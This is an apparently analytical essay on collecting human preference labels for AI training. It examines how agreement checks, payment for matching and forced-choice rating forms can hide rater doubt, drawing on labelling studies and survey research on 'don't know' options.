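Companies that employ labellers in offices use more human review. At the two Indian centres in *Making Data Work Count* (2023), senior annotators checked the work of entry-level ones. In *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan found three layers of review at Indian labelling companies. One analyst for every four or five annotators checked every label, a senior analyst checked a sample, and a project manager looked at the work before delivery. By delivery, the companies usually reported about 98% accuracy, as defined by the client's requirements.

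On open platforms, the requester (whoever posts the task) often decides which work to accept. Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Problems with Proxies*, interviewed 52 requesters, 38 collecting data for research and 14 for commercial products. Some took the most common label as correct and rejected submissions that differed from it. Others compared submissions with their own answers. Many also required workers to have a minimum past approval rate, which three requesters set at 95%, 98% and 99% respectively. The sample wasn't representative, and students found many of the requesters through their own networks.

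Together, these rules can shut workers out of future tasks for disagreeing with the majority. A worker with 1,000 completed tasks and five rejections has an approval rate of 99.5%. If the worker then does ten comparisons, each a separate task, and the requester rejects all ten for differing from the majority, the rate falls to 98.5%. The worker can no longer take tasks from anyone who requires 99%. Ten answers that followed the majority would have left the rate at 99.5%.

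### What a high kappa can hide

Two raters who guess will sometimes match by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common agreement coefficient for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (po - pe)/(1 - pe)

Here po is the share of comparisons on which the raters agree, and pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater picks each option. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters, as James explains.

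Suppose two raters judge 100 comparisons. In 60 of them, one answer is clearly better and both raters see it. In the other 40, the answers are nearly equal. The order of the answers is random, so each rater picks A about as often as B, and the agreement expected by chance (pe) is 0.5. If both raters flip a coin on the 40 close comparisons, they agree on about 20 of them. They then agree on about 80 of the 100, and kappa is (0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.6. If both raters instead pick the longer answer in the close comparisons, they agree on all 100 and kappa rises to 1, although they know no more about which of those answers are better.

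The table shows other ways of handling the 40 close comparisons. The last two rows assume a form with a "tie" button, which changes pe.

| What the raters do on the 40 close comparisons | Agreement on all 100 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Both flip coins | 80% | 0.60 |
| Each picks the longer answer 80% of the time | 87% | 0.74 |
| Both always pick the longer answer | 100% | 1.00 |
| One marks ties, the other flips coins | 60% | 0.43 |
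| Both mark ties | 100% | 1.00 |

Kappa is 1 whether the raters record their doubt as ties or hide it by following a shared rule, here choosing the longer answer. The correction for chance doesn't distinguish the two cases, because pe covers only the matches that independent guesses would produce, and raters who follow the same rule aren't guessing independently. A soft label wouldn't show the doubt either, since it would record 100% for the longer answer on 40 comparisons where neither rater had a real preference.

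A rater who marks ties when unsure, while a colleague picks at random, lowers kappa from 0.60 to 0.43. A manager who looks only at kappa might mistake the first rater's admitted doubt for carelessness.

The same problem can arise in a hiring test like OpenAI's for InstructGPT, which had a 75% threshold for agreement with the researchers. Suppose a company applied that threshold to these 100 comparisons, and its researchers had named a winner for each. A candidate who flipped coins on the 40 close ones would match about 80 answers and usually pass, while one who marked them all as ties would match 60 and fail. The test would select people who name winners, even if nobody learned to conform.

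A company can also raise agreement after the raters have finished, by deleting every comparison on which they differed. For the two coin-flipping raters, this leaves about 80 comparisons, with perfect agreement and a kappa of 1. A quarter of the remaining labels are coin flips that happened to match, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the 60 sound ones.

Keeping only the most similar judgements can even remove all recorded disagreement. When five raters each choose between two options, at least three always agree, so a company that keeps only three matching choices will record unanimous agreement even if all five raters chose at random. Nvidia selected judgements in a similar way for HelpSteer3-Preference, but its raters used a scale to show how strong their preference was, so the three judgements it kept could still differ.

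Removing raters entirely can change which verdict wins as well as how unanimous it looks. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent raters, 18.6% of majority verdicts reversed. Raters can agree because the comparisons are easy or the instructions are clear, so the claim in *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, that high agreement scores require the removal of divergent raters or labels is too strong. But a high kappa alone doesn't show which of these produced the agreement.

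### Paying raters to match

Economists and computer scientists have studied a simple version of this situation, called output agreement, in which people are rewarded for giving the same answer as someone else. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) traces the idea to a computer game that von Ahn and Dabbish introduced in 2004. Two players saw the same image, typed labels for it, and scored if their labels matched. The game produced large numbers of image labels cheaply, without anyone needing to know the right answers in advance.

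Suppose a company pays raters 10 cents whenever their choice matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. A rater who leans towards answer A but expects 70% of colleagues to pick B can expect to earn 3 cents on average by choosing A and 7 by choosing B. If the rater has to match the majority of five colleagues instead, the figures become 1.6 and 8.4 cents, because a majority of five is more likely than a single colleague to pick the more popular answer. Checking against a majority therefore gives raters with unusual opinions a stronger incentive to answer as they expect others to.

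A rater who sees a tie when nobody else does fares even worse by marking it, earning nothing because the answer never matches anyone else's. Choosing A or B at random would earn 5 cents on average if the other raters split evenly between them, and choosing the answer that 70% of them prefer would earn 7 cents on average.

When raters are paid for agreeing with colleagues, marking a tie pays best only if they expect ties to be more common than either answer, which requires more than a third of colleagues to choose a tie. In the MultiPref dataset, 26.3% of judgements were ties. A rater who expected that rate on every comparison, with the rest split evenly between the two answers, would match a colleague 26% of the time by marking a tie and 37% of the time by picking a winner at random. If most raters already mark close comparisons as ties, however, the same payment rewards ties on those comparisons.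 Paying for agreement favours whatever convention the raters share, which could be admitting doubt or calling everything a tie.

Honest answers earn the most when all raters think their own answer is the most common one. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) gives the example of someone who makes an observation and believes there is a 70% chance that a colleague has made the same one. Many clear comparisons are probably like this. People may also overestimate how many others share their opinion (the false-consensus effect), which would lead some raters with unusual views to answer honestly. Raters have an incentive to misreport mainly when they know their view is unusual or have no view.

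An expert who is sure of an answer may still expect other raters to choose differently. A baker may know that the fix in one sourdough answer fails in a cold kitchen, but expect colleagues who don't bake to prefer that answer. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, show that output agreement draws out what people know in common instead of their private knowledge. If the baker answered to match the others, the data would not record what the baker knows about the fix.

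Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, examine what happens to people who are only slightly sure. In their model, each person forms an impression on a continuous scale but can report only "high" or "low". The impression has a part that everyone shares and a part specific to that person, and both average zero. For example, a teacher asks students grading one another's essays to report "high" if their impression is above 0.1.

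1. A grader with an impression of 0.11 should report "high". But some of that impression is probably personal, so the grader expects only about 48% of the others to be above 0.1. Reporting "low" pays slightly more.
2. When graders just above 0.1 switch to "low", the effective cut-off rises to, say, 0.13. Graders just above 0.13 now have the same reason to switch.
3. The cut-off keeps rising until everyone reports "low" whatever they think of the essay. Agreement is then perfect and the grades contain no information.

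If the teacher sets the cut-off at exactly zero, honest reporting is rewarded, but any small error in the cut-off starts the same drift, upwards or downwards. In a comparison, "low" might correspond to picking an answer without expressing doubt. The raters with the weakest opinions would switch first, so their doubt would be the first to disappear from the data.

Real rating work probably wouldn't drift this far. The model assumes that people earn money only for matching and adjust to one another over time, but many raters never see their colleagues' answers. Check questions with clear answers would also penalise anyone who ignored the content completely, though they would do little to stop the drift on close comparisons. Nobody could tell that something had gone wrong just from what raters earn for matching. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016), which studies payment for agreement as a way to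 encourage effort, shows that if all workers reversed their answers, each would earn the same as before.

### What workers describe

Miceli and Posada found that some workers learn from one another how others would answer. Between 2019 and 2021, they carried out 55 interviews and collected 210 instruction documents in a study of three platforms used by workers in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina. Platform workers exchanged advice on Facebook, Discord and WhatsApp, and many of their groups supplied guides so that members would not diverge from the majority and lose accuracy points.

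Some of the agreement that resulted from these guides may have reflected a real understanding of the labels. Most of the workers interviewed knew little English, and the instructions were in English or came with a faulty automatic translation. The guides translated the labels, explained them with examples, and gave tips for avoiding bans. A worker who used one could have learned both what a label meant and which answer was safe.

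The workers had good reason to look for the safe answer. All the platform workers interviewed said that the software often banned them from tasks. They had to earn between $5 and $12 before they could withdraw any money, and they lost their unpaid earnings if they were banned before then. Average earnings were about $20 a week.

Some workers knew that the requester's view differed from theirs. Gonzalo, who labelled hate speech, said that requesters would not count a sentence like "kick the latinos out" as hateful, though a Latino would read it differently. He said that requesters marked work as wrong if it differed from their own view. Gonzalo doesn't seem to have been in doubt about the sentence. If he gave the expected label, the data would not show that he and the requester disagreed, even though both were sure.

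Workers were sometimes told outright to give the majority view. In one search-engine task, the query "apple" could mean the computer brand, the fruit or the music company, and workers were told to consider only "the dominant or common interpretations" unless they had a compelling reason not to. This rule is sensible for building a search engine, but the label doesn't record whether the worker found the query ambiguous.

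Raters can have a reason to conform even when nobody threatens to withhold their pay. Workers at the Argentine company earned a salary, and they also deferred to the client. Teams held "criteria alignment" meetings so that everyone would think the same way. Most workers said that when the instructions left them unsure, they followed the client's opinion because the client knew what the system was for.

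Munir and colleagues generalise from such accounts. They write that the threat of non-payment makes workers in the Global South suppress their own cultural views and guess "what the requester wants". The review's 346 papers don't all bear on this claim, for which it cites three interview studies. Miceli and Posada's is the most relevant, and the other two give it less support:

- Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed 25 Indian annotators, ten people who ran labelling operations and 12 practitioners who used labelled data. Most of the annotators had worked on images or video for the car industry, and most of those in work had full-time jobs. One described a client who rejected a batch because the labels didn't separate dry grass from gravel, a distinction missing from the original guidelines. The annotator objected that it made no difference to a car when a fence stood in between, but the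 objection was dismissed as laziness. This shows annotators having to follow a client's wishes, but not because they would otherwise go unpaid.
- Varanasi, Siddarth and colleagues (2022), in *Feeling Proud, Feeling Embarrassed*, studied low-income women who used a crowd-work platform in India. Their main subject is the women's experience of taking up the work, including the need to ask relatives for permission.

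None of this work closely resembles choosing between two chatbot answers. In the nearest task in Miceli and Posada's study, workers judged which of two lists of search suggestions was better. Preference raters may find it harder to predict the majority's choice, because each pair of answers is new. But a group could settle on a rule such as "pick the longer one", which raters can apply to any pair. Raters who follow it would also pass a check for consistent answers to repeated items.

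### What the checks do well

Without checks, a company could not tell a rater who flips coins on 40 difficult comparisons from one who flips coins on all 100. Kappa, measured against a careful colleague, would be about 0.6 for the first and 0 for the second. Requesters in the study by Rothschild and colleagues described workers who clicked at random or very quickly to collect payment. One requester began using attention checks after losing trust in the workers. But such checks can be excessive, and workers called another requester an "evil genius" because the checks made the task so hard to complete properly.

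Human reviewers can catch faults that automatic checks miss. An annotator in *Whose AI Dream?* described a labelling program that moved boxes out of place just before it crashed. A script that checked only for missing boxes would pass those images, but a reviewer who knew about the crashes could spot the error. Hidden test items can also be used without punishing annotators. A technical lead in the same study used them to find annotators who "might be struggling".

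Low agreement can also result from a fault in the task. James lists vague instructions, too little training and the subjectivity of the task as possible causes. A manager at a Bulgarian labelling company told Miceli and Posada that problems usually came from misunderstood requirements or different interpretations, and less often from laziness. In such cases, better instructions would raise agreement without hiding anyone's doubt. Yolima, a platform worker in Venezuela, made most of her mistakes on parts of a bathroom, because the platform's English categories didn't match her own words for a shower or a laundry sink. Learning the categories would make her agree with other workers more often and make her labels more useful.

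Agreement checks are harder to justify when the task has no shared standard for raters to learn. James cites researchers who consider fixed thresholds for agreement coefficients too rigid for subjective work. In the 100 comparisons above, two raters who see no difference in the 40 close pairs and guess independently cannot expect a kappa above 0.6. If their manager demands 0.8, they can reach it by marking the same pairs as ties, if the form allows that, or by finding a rule that makes their guesses match.

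### Telling conformity from skill

Rising agreement fits both explanations, so a company would need other evidence to find out what its raters had learned. Several tests could help:

| Test | If raters have learned skill | If raters have learned to conform |
|---|---|---|
| Give them new factual comparisons that experts can verify, without feedback | They choose the correct answer more often | They agree more often but are no more accurate |
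| Give them pairs with the same content, one padded with extra words | They mark a tie or object to the padding | They pick whichever version the group's rule favours |
| Stop paying or approving them according to agreement | Their choices stay much the same | Some choices move back towards their own opinions |
| Ask which answer they prefer and which most raters would choose | Their earlier labels match their preferences | Their earlier labels match their predictions when the two differ |

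No single test would settle whether agreement checks teach raters to answer as others would. Raters who consistently choose the padded version of an answer, for example, may honestly prefer longer answers. Comparing their choices with ones they made before they had any feedback would help to rule this out.

An experiment could separate the causes better. A company could randomly assign new raters to three groups and record their judgements before giving any feedback. It would then tell the first group only whether they had matched the majority, give the second group reasons for the preferred answer, and give the third group no feedback. If the first group came to agree more on close comparisons without becoming more accurate on the factual ones, the feedback would have taught them to conform. The raters would need to be new because people who have followed a rule for months may keep following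 it out of habit, even when nobody is checking.

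## What happens when an "unsure" or "equal" option is removed or offered?

If a form has no "equal" or "unsure" option, nearly everyone who would have used it picks an answer instead. Those picks are more informative in some tasks than in others. When raters compared two documents side by side, their forced picks seem to have beaten chance on pairs that other raters called equal. On factual survey questions, people who would have said "don't know" mostly did no better than guessing. In both cases, you can't tell from the data which picks were guesses. Offering the option doesn't fully solve this, because some people use it far more readily than others.

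### The forms in use

Forms for comparing language models' answers differ in whether they let annotators rate two answers as equal. Anthropic's form uses an eight-point scale with no midpoint, while Chatbot Arena's has buttons for a tie and for "both are bad".

Recent audio studies also collect comparisons, and they describe the rating form and what happened to the answers. Listeners compared automatic transcriptions of music in *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026), synthetic speech in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), frequency curves for playback in *An Adaptive Method for Target Curve Selection* (2025) and computer-generated music in *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025). Listeners in *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) chose between versions of the same speech from different enhancement systems.

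| Options on the form | Project | What the researchers did with the answers |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, plus a confidence rating | *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* | Used only the choice in the main ranking |
| Eight points, no midpoint | Anthropic, 2022 | Kept only the winner |
| Slider from "A is better" through "Same" to "B is better" | *An Adaptive Method for Target Curve Selection* | Treated each rating as a plain win for A or B |
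| A, B or tie | *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* | Dropped ties before measuring agreement |
| A, B, "both good" or "both bad" | *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* | Turned the choices into a single ranking |
| A, B or "no preference" | *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* | Analysed how often listeners had a preference as a separate result |

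In most of these projects, raters could express doubt but the main analysis ignored it, so adding an "unsure" or "equal" button does little by itself. The wording of the buttons also matters. If the only options for a tie are "both good" and "both bad", a listener who can't choose between two mediocre voices has to judge their quality and can't record doubt.

How researchers treat ties makes little difference for some purposes. Lee tried dropping them, splitting each into two half-votes, and counting them all against one of the models. For closely matched models in Chatbot Arena, the preference stayed small each time, and telling the models apart still took thousands of judgements. Dropping ties barely changes the result when the other votes split almost evenly, but changes it much more when they are lopsided.

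### Why force a choice?

The argument for forced choice comes from research on perception, where people who feel they are guessing are often right more than half the time. A listener may notice no difference between two recordings and still pick the cleaner one 56 times out of 100. A "no preference" answer would hide this ability. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* notes that offering "no preference" goes against ISO 5495, an international standard for paired comparisons, though researchers still debate the option's effects.

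Suppose several raters who are each right 56% of the time judge the same pair independently, and the majority decides:

| Raters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 5 | 61% |
| 101 | 89% |
| 401 | 99% |

If all 101 people had clicked "tie", nobody could have recovered the answer. Few projects pay that many people to judge one pair, but a reward model learns from many similar pairs, so a slight preference that recurs across them may still be useful.

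Real groups also include people who can see the difference. Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, and A is better. Fifty feel sure, and 90% of them are right. The other fifty feel they are guessing, and 56% of them would be right if they had to choose.

| What the developer does | Votes for A | Votes for B | Share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces everyone to choose | 73 | 27 | 73% |
| Allows ties and splits each into two half-votes | 70 | 30 | 70% |
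| Allows ties and drops them | 45 | 5 | 90% |

Forced choice gives an accurate estimate of how often these raters would pick A. Counting each tie as half a vote for each option slightly understates their preference. Discarding the ties gives the most one-sided result, so a form with a "tie" button can make the data look more certain than a forced choice would.

### An experiment with and without a "tie" button

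Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, compared three rating forms on a platform for small online tasks. Raters graded single documents in the first, chose the more relevant of two documents in the second, and could also call the two equivalent in the third. The study used 12 web searches with 12 documents each, which gave 792 pairs. Trained judges had already graded the documents for TREC, a programme for testing search engines. At least three raters judged each item, and a vote weighted by their accuracy on check questions settled any disagreements.

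| | Grades for single documents | Forced choice | Choice with a "tie" button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among raters (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Agreement with the trained judges (Cohen's kappa) | 0.28 | 0.36 or 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Seconds to answer after reading | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Total seconds, including reading | 24 | 34 | 32 |

Forced choice has two figures for agreement with the trained judges because those judges gave both documents the same grade in 216 of the 792 pairs, and a forced choice can never match a tie. Counting all 216 as disagreements gives an agreement of 0.36, which is lower than for the form with a "tie" button. Hui and Berberich instead assumed that trained judges who had to choose would have agreed with half of the crowd workers' picks in these pairs, which gives 0.53. They conclude that offering ties significantly lowers the quality of crowdsourced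 labels, but this conclusion depends on that assumption.

The other 576 pairs are a better test, because the trained judges' grades do name a winner:

| Raters' combined label | Forced choice | Choice with a "tie" button |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 81% | 62% |
| Tie | (not offered) | 31% |
| Wrong | 19% | 7% |

Without the "tie" button, the share of correct labels was about 20 points higher and the share of wrong labels about 12 points higher. If the raters were otherwise comparable, roughly 63% of the labels that would have been ties were correct. This supports forced choice, because the raters knew something about many of the pairs they would have called equal. But the button also separated good labels from poor ones, since raters who had it and still chose a winner were right 90% of the time.

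For the 216 pairs with equal grades, the forced labels split 47–53 between the two documents, much as coin flips would. Each label still went into the data as a win for one document. Some of these wins may reflect real differences that the grades were too coarse to capture.

Hui and Berberich also investigated why agreement fell when raters could call ties. Raters might disagree more simply because they had three options instead of two, so the researchers merged options and recalculated kappa. Counting every tie as a win for A gave 0.25, and counting every tie as a win for B gave 0.27, so reducing the number of options did not restore agreement. When they merged the two kinds of win, so that the options were "tie" and "not a tie", kappa fell to 0.07. Raters agreed fairly well on which document was better, but their agreement on which pairs were tied was barely above chance. Hui and Berberich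 infer that raters have different thresholds for how large a difference must be to count.

The ties were also inconsistent with one another. Under forced choice, when A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C in 96% of sets of three documents. With ties allowed, the equivalent figure was 75%, and it fell to 32% for sets with at least two ties. Even a careful rater may see no difference between A and B or between B and C, yet notice the larger difference between A and C. The inconsistency is mainly a problem for developers who want to save money by inferring some ties from others.

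The button didn't save raters time overall. They took slightly longer to answer when they had it, but both that difference and the difference in total time could be due to chance. These raters earned $0.15 for nine pairs, or about $1.80 an hour at the average pace, so better-paid raters might use the button more carefully.

### What forced choice hides

In the example with 100 raters, the forced result of 73–27 doesn't show that half the raters were guessing, because 100 people who each leaned moderately towards A could produce the same result. A developer who knew which votes were guesses could give them less weight. If raters judge independently and both answers are equally likely to be right beforehand, the best weight for a vote is the logarithm of its odds of being right. That weight is 2.20 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.24 for one who is right 56% of the time, so a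 sure rater's vote should count about nine times as much as a guess.

Knowing which raters are guessing can change which answer should win. Suppose two raters are sure that A is better and three others guess B. A simple majority chooses B. With the weights above, A scores 4.39 and B scores 0.72, which puts the odds that A is better at about 39 to 1. A form could get the benefits of both designs by making raters choose and then asking whether they were guessing. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* did nearly this by recording confidence alongside each of its 3,180 forced choices.

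An even split is also ambiguous, because listeners may hear no difference or may disagree about which recording is better. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* gives this as a reason to offer "no preference", which separates the two cases. It also includes a separate test of whether listeners can tell the recordings apart, with the expectation that those who can't will express no preference. Making the same distinction in a language model project would show whether two answers are interchangeable or suit different users.

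Guesses may also lean towards one answer for reasons other than quality. In the pilot for *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, raters chose recording B in 52.4% of the musicality judgements that named a winner, even though the order was random. This lean is small, but it's two-fifths as large as the one in the 56% example. Random order stops a preference for one position from favouring either system, but it doesn't remove a shared preference for answers without a hedge. Forced choice would record that preference just as it records a difference in quality that raters only half noticed.

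### What happens to estimates when raters can call ties

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, recommend forced choice, mainly because of a computer simulation that they ran 10,000 times. They simulated people comparing five images, each better than the one before by enough that 75% of people would choose it. When the simulated people could answer "no preference", they did so whenever the difference between two images fell below a threshold that varied from person to person. The program then counted each tie as half a vote for each image and estimated the quality of the images.

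Allowing ties made the confidence intervals narrower but the estimates less accurate. The estimates consistently understated the differences between images, for the same reason that half-votes gave 70% instead of 73% in the example above. Anyone comparing the methods only by the width of their intervals would therefore have chosen the less accurate one.

The simulation shows a problem with half-votes that a better statistical model could fix. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk note that a model could treat ties as a separate outcome and estimate how readily people call them. Such a model would require extra data, such as people's answers to pairs of identical images, and their software doesn't support it. The simulation assumes that everyone who calls a tie has a slight real preference. If the images were equal, half-votes would give the right answer.

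Even experts differ in how often they call ties. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists in Chinese painting compare works on five qualities, including brush technique and composition. The specialists could choose either painting or a tie, and they had to look at each pair for at least ten seconds. At least one specialist never called a tie, while another called one in 25.7% of judgements.

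Specialists who called more ties agreed less with their panel's consensus. Zhao and colleagues suggest that excessive ties hide real differences in quality, and Hui and Berberich's results make this plausible. A simpler explanation is that the consensus came from a ranking of the paintings, and a specialist who calls many ties provides fewer wins and losses for building a ranking. That specialist's ranking would probably match the consensus less well even if every tie were correct. With only 15 specialists, one or two unusual people could also account for much of the pattern.

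Each specialist repeated 30 pairs and gave the same answer 78% to 93% of the time. Comparing these figures with their tie rates would help show whether the specialists who called many ties were less reliable. Zhao and colleagues reviewed the specialists who differed most from the consensus but kept all of them. If they had removed people for disagreeing, they would probably have lost some of those who called the most ties.

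### "Don't know" in opinion surveys

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether to offer a "don't know" option. Without one, people may invent an opinion because they have to answer. But Krosnick and colleagues argued in 2002 that the option encourages satisficing, which means taking a shortcut instead of thinking the question through. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024) describes their study, which used face-to-face and telephone interviews from around 1990 and found that offering "don't know" reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality. Many survey organisations now leave the option out.

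Elkjær and Wlezien tested this again online with 4,810 people in the United States. Everyone was asked eight questions about policies, such as the minimum wage and the estate tax, and could skip any of them. A random half also had a "don't know" option. People without the option skipped 10 of 19,240 questions, while those with it skipped or answered "don't know" 2,868 times (15%). A rating form that lets people skip may therefore record almost no uncertainty unless it also offers a "don't know" option.

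The "don't know" option had the most effect on the questions people knew least about. On the estate tax, 38.5% chose it, compared with about 6–13% on six of the other questions. People who were offered the option but gave an opinion were surer of their answers than people who weren't offered it, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax.

Support for the policies looked broader when people had to give an opinion. Without a "don't know" option, 67.3% of all respondents backed the average policy, compared with 58.8% when the option was offered. But among people who gave an opinion, the balance between support and opposition moved by only about one percentage point, which could be chance. By subtraction, the people who would have said "don't know" seem to have split about 57–43 in the same direction as everyone else. This is close to the 56% in the worked example, but opinion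 questions have no right answers, so the lean could come from a slight real preference or a shortcut that many people share.

Among people who knew little about politics, removing the "don't know" option tended to make opinion look more evenly divided. When these people had to choose, they split almost evenly on whether to keep the estate tax, but when they could say "don't know", only 39% of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep it. Several other questions showed the same effect, but those on capital gains tax, border security and vaccine mandates did not. Where it appeared, the effect made the group look less certain than it was, as random guessing would.

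Graham (2021), in *“We Don’t Know” Means “They’re Not Sure”*, examined 161 questions from 11 surveys and found that the share of people who said "don't know" explained about half of the variation between questions in how confident the other respondents were. So if a developer offers an "unsure" option to some raters, their answers might help identify comparisons on which other raters are also unsure.

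People choose "don't know" for reasons besides ignorance. *Scale sensitive response behavior* lists several from earlier research, including mixed feelings, a neutral view that the form has no option for, and confusion about the question or the scale. A rating form with "don't know" but no "tie" button would probably record some ties as "don't know".

### Do people who say "don't know" know the answer?

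Factual questions allow a stronger test, because researchers can check whether people who switch from "don't know" to an answer do better than chance. Luskin and Bullock (2011) found no evidence that people were hiding knowledge in a randomised experiment with live interviews. Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008), in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, had also found little partial knowledge behind "don't know" answers.

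Ghassim tested the option in a larger experiment, *How Explicit "I Don't Know" Options Affect Survey Responses*, which surveyed more than 32,000 people in ten countries in 2021. When knowledge questions offered "don't know", right answers fell as a share of all responses but rose as a share of the answers that people gave. The example with 100 raters has the same pattern. Forced choice produces 73 right votes out of 100, whereas the form with ties produces 45 out of 50, excluding ties. Ghassim concludes that the option discourages guessing and cheating, and that its benefits grow as questions become harder.

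These results seem to conflict with those of Hui and Berberich, whose raters did have some hidden knowledge, but the difference may come from the task. A rater who has just read two documents has plenty of evidence about both and may have noticed more than they can explain, while someone who has never heard of a politician has little basis for guessing what office that person holds. The case for forced choice is therefore stronger when a comparison depends on what is on the screen than when it depends on facts the rater may not know.

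### When workers say "don't know" too often

Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option*, repeated the Luskin and Bullock experiment online and found an exception. They asked people five factual questions about politics. At random, the instructions either encouraged people to guess when they were unsure or encouraged them to say "don't know". People came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, Google Surveys and the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey. The *Supplement for Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option* gives the average effect of encouraging guesses:

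| Platform | Change in "don't know" answers | Extra right answers expected by luck | Actual change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | -0.33 | +0.11 | +0.30 |
| Congressional study | -0.14 | +0.05 | -0.06 |
| Google Surveys | -0.12 | +0.04 | +0.03 |

On the other two platforms, people who gave up "don't know" did no better than chance, but on Mechanical Turk they got nearly three times as many answers right as chance would predict. Taken at face value, the Mechanical Turk result means that people could give the right answer in about nine in ten of the cases where they gave up "don't know".

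Brown and Pope attribute this to quality control. Mechanical Turk workers regularly face attention checks and similar tests, and they learn to avoid errors. If a wrong answer might count against them and "don't know" won't, "don't know" is the safer choice even when they have a good idea of the answer. Quality control can therefore lead workers to express too much doubt as well as too little.

The standard error for the gain in right answers is 0.088, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.47, and the lower figure is barely more than luck would produce. The difference between platforms is also uncertain. Weighting the congressional sample to match the population shrinks its difference from Mechanical Turk from 0.36 to 0.20, which could be chance, although the difference becomes clear again after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics.

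No one randomly assigned workers to years of attention checks, so something else about them could explain the result. According to the supplement, Mechanical Turk workers did about as well as everyone else when encouraged to say "don't know", and did better only when encouraged to guess. This makes it unlikely that they simply knew more about politics. But they may have looked up the answers once the instructions discouraged "don't know", which would also explain why so many of the extra answers were right.

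### The penalised answer

Brown and Pope's explanation fits what agreement checks would do to preference data, though the effect is reversed. In their survey, "don't know" was safer than risking a wrong answer, so cautious workers had a reason to choose it. If a check question's answer key names a winner, the check penalises ties, and the same workers would avoid them.

Rewards can have the same effect. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013) found that small payments for right answers and for "don't know" sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions. Some of the partisan answers had evidently expressed loyalty more than belief.

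Offering an "unsure" option may not be enough to get raters to use it. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *The Science of Data Collection*, describe an experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022) in which half of the people labelling data had a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels didn't change. Eckman and colleagues take this as a sign that the option doesn't encourage raters to avoid thinking. Raters could also have passed over the option because the items were easy, or because they thought admitting doubt would look bad.

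They suggest reminding raters who often choose "don't know" that the task is important, which could add to that pressure. The reminder might deter people who use the option to save effort, but raters who honestly found many items hard would get it too and might start guessing.

### How far does this apply to preferences?

None of these experiments used answers from a language model, though some are closer than others to the task of comparing such answers. Comparing two answers about the dosage of a medicine is similar to answering a knowledge question, because one answer can be wrong and an expert can check. Forcing raters to choose can reveal partial knowledge, and a developer can measure how often their choices are right. A choice between two poems can't be checked this way, and even if a rater makes the same choice again, it may only reflect a habit.

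Opinion surveys are closer to the poems, which is why Eckman and colleagues compare the feedback used to train language models to survey questions. But a survey respondent answers each question once and usually faces no consequences for the answer. A rater answers the same kind of question hundreds of times, often with training and feedback, and has more opportunity to learn which answers cause trouble. The Mechanical Turk result may transfer best here, because it concerns how people respond to being checked and preference raters are checked in similar ways.

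Many comparisons combine both kinds of question, and a single "unsure" button can't record how sure the rater is about each. For example, a rater may have no idea which sourdough advice is correct but be sure that the answer shouldn't open with a hedge.

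## When do forced guesses make a reward model overconfident?

Forced guesses alone make a reward model less certain, because random clicks pull every recorded preference towards 50–50. The model becomes overconfident when raters guess alike, when a developer reduces several votes to one label, or when the model is flexible enough to memorise single labels. In the most direct test, reward models were about as confident on comparisons that divided the raters as on those where raters agreed. That test used models from 2024, and most newer studies don't measure contested comparisons separately. A language model trained against a reward model can also turn even a small difference in reward into consistent behaviour.

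### Random guesses shrink the margin

Suppose 90% of careful raters prefer answer A, which corresponds to a margin of 2.20. If 30% of the labels are coin flips, A wins 78% of the time (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5) and the margin falls to 1.27. A reward model that fits these labels will understate how strongly careful raters prefer A.

More generally, let p be the share of careful raters who choose A, g the share of labels that are guesses, and c the share of guesses that go to A. Then

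recorded share for A = (1 - g) × p + g × c

The recorded share always lies between p and c, so guesses inflate a preference for A only if guessers choose A more often than careful raters do. If the guessers in the example chose A 80% of the time, the recorded share would still fall to 87%. Guesses are therefore unlikely to inflate a clear preference, but when careful raters are evenly split, any tendency guessers share towards one response will create a recorded preference for it.

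The recorded share doesn't show how many raters were guessing. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that when raters with no preference choose either answer with equal probability, forced choices reveal only the net preference. A 60–40 record could mean that 80% of raters had no preference and the other 20% all chose A (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). More forced choices wouldn't help. Repeating comparisons would separate stable disagreement from wavering, as in the earlier 60–40 example, but only an option to abstain would reveal the share with no preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimates only on synthetic data.

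### Majority votes enlarge it

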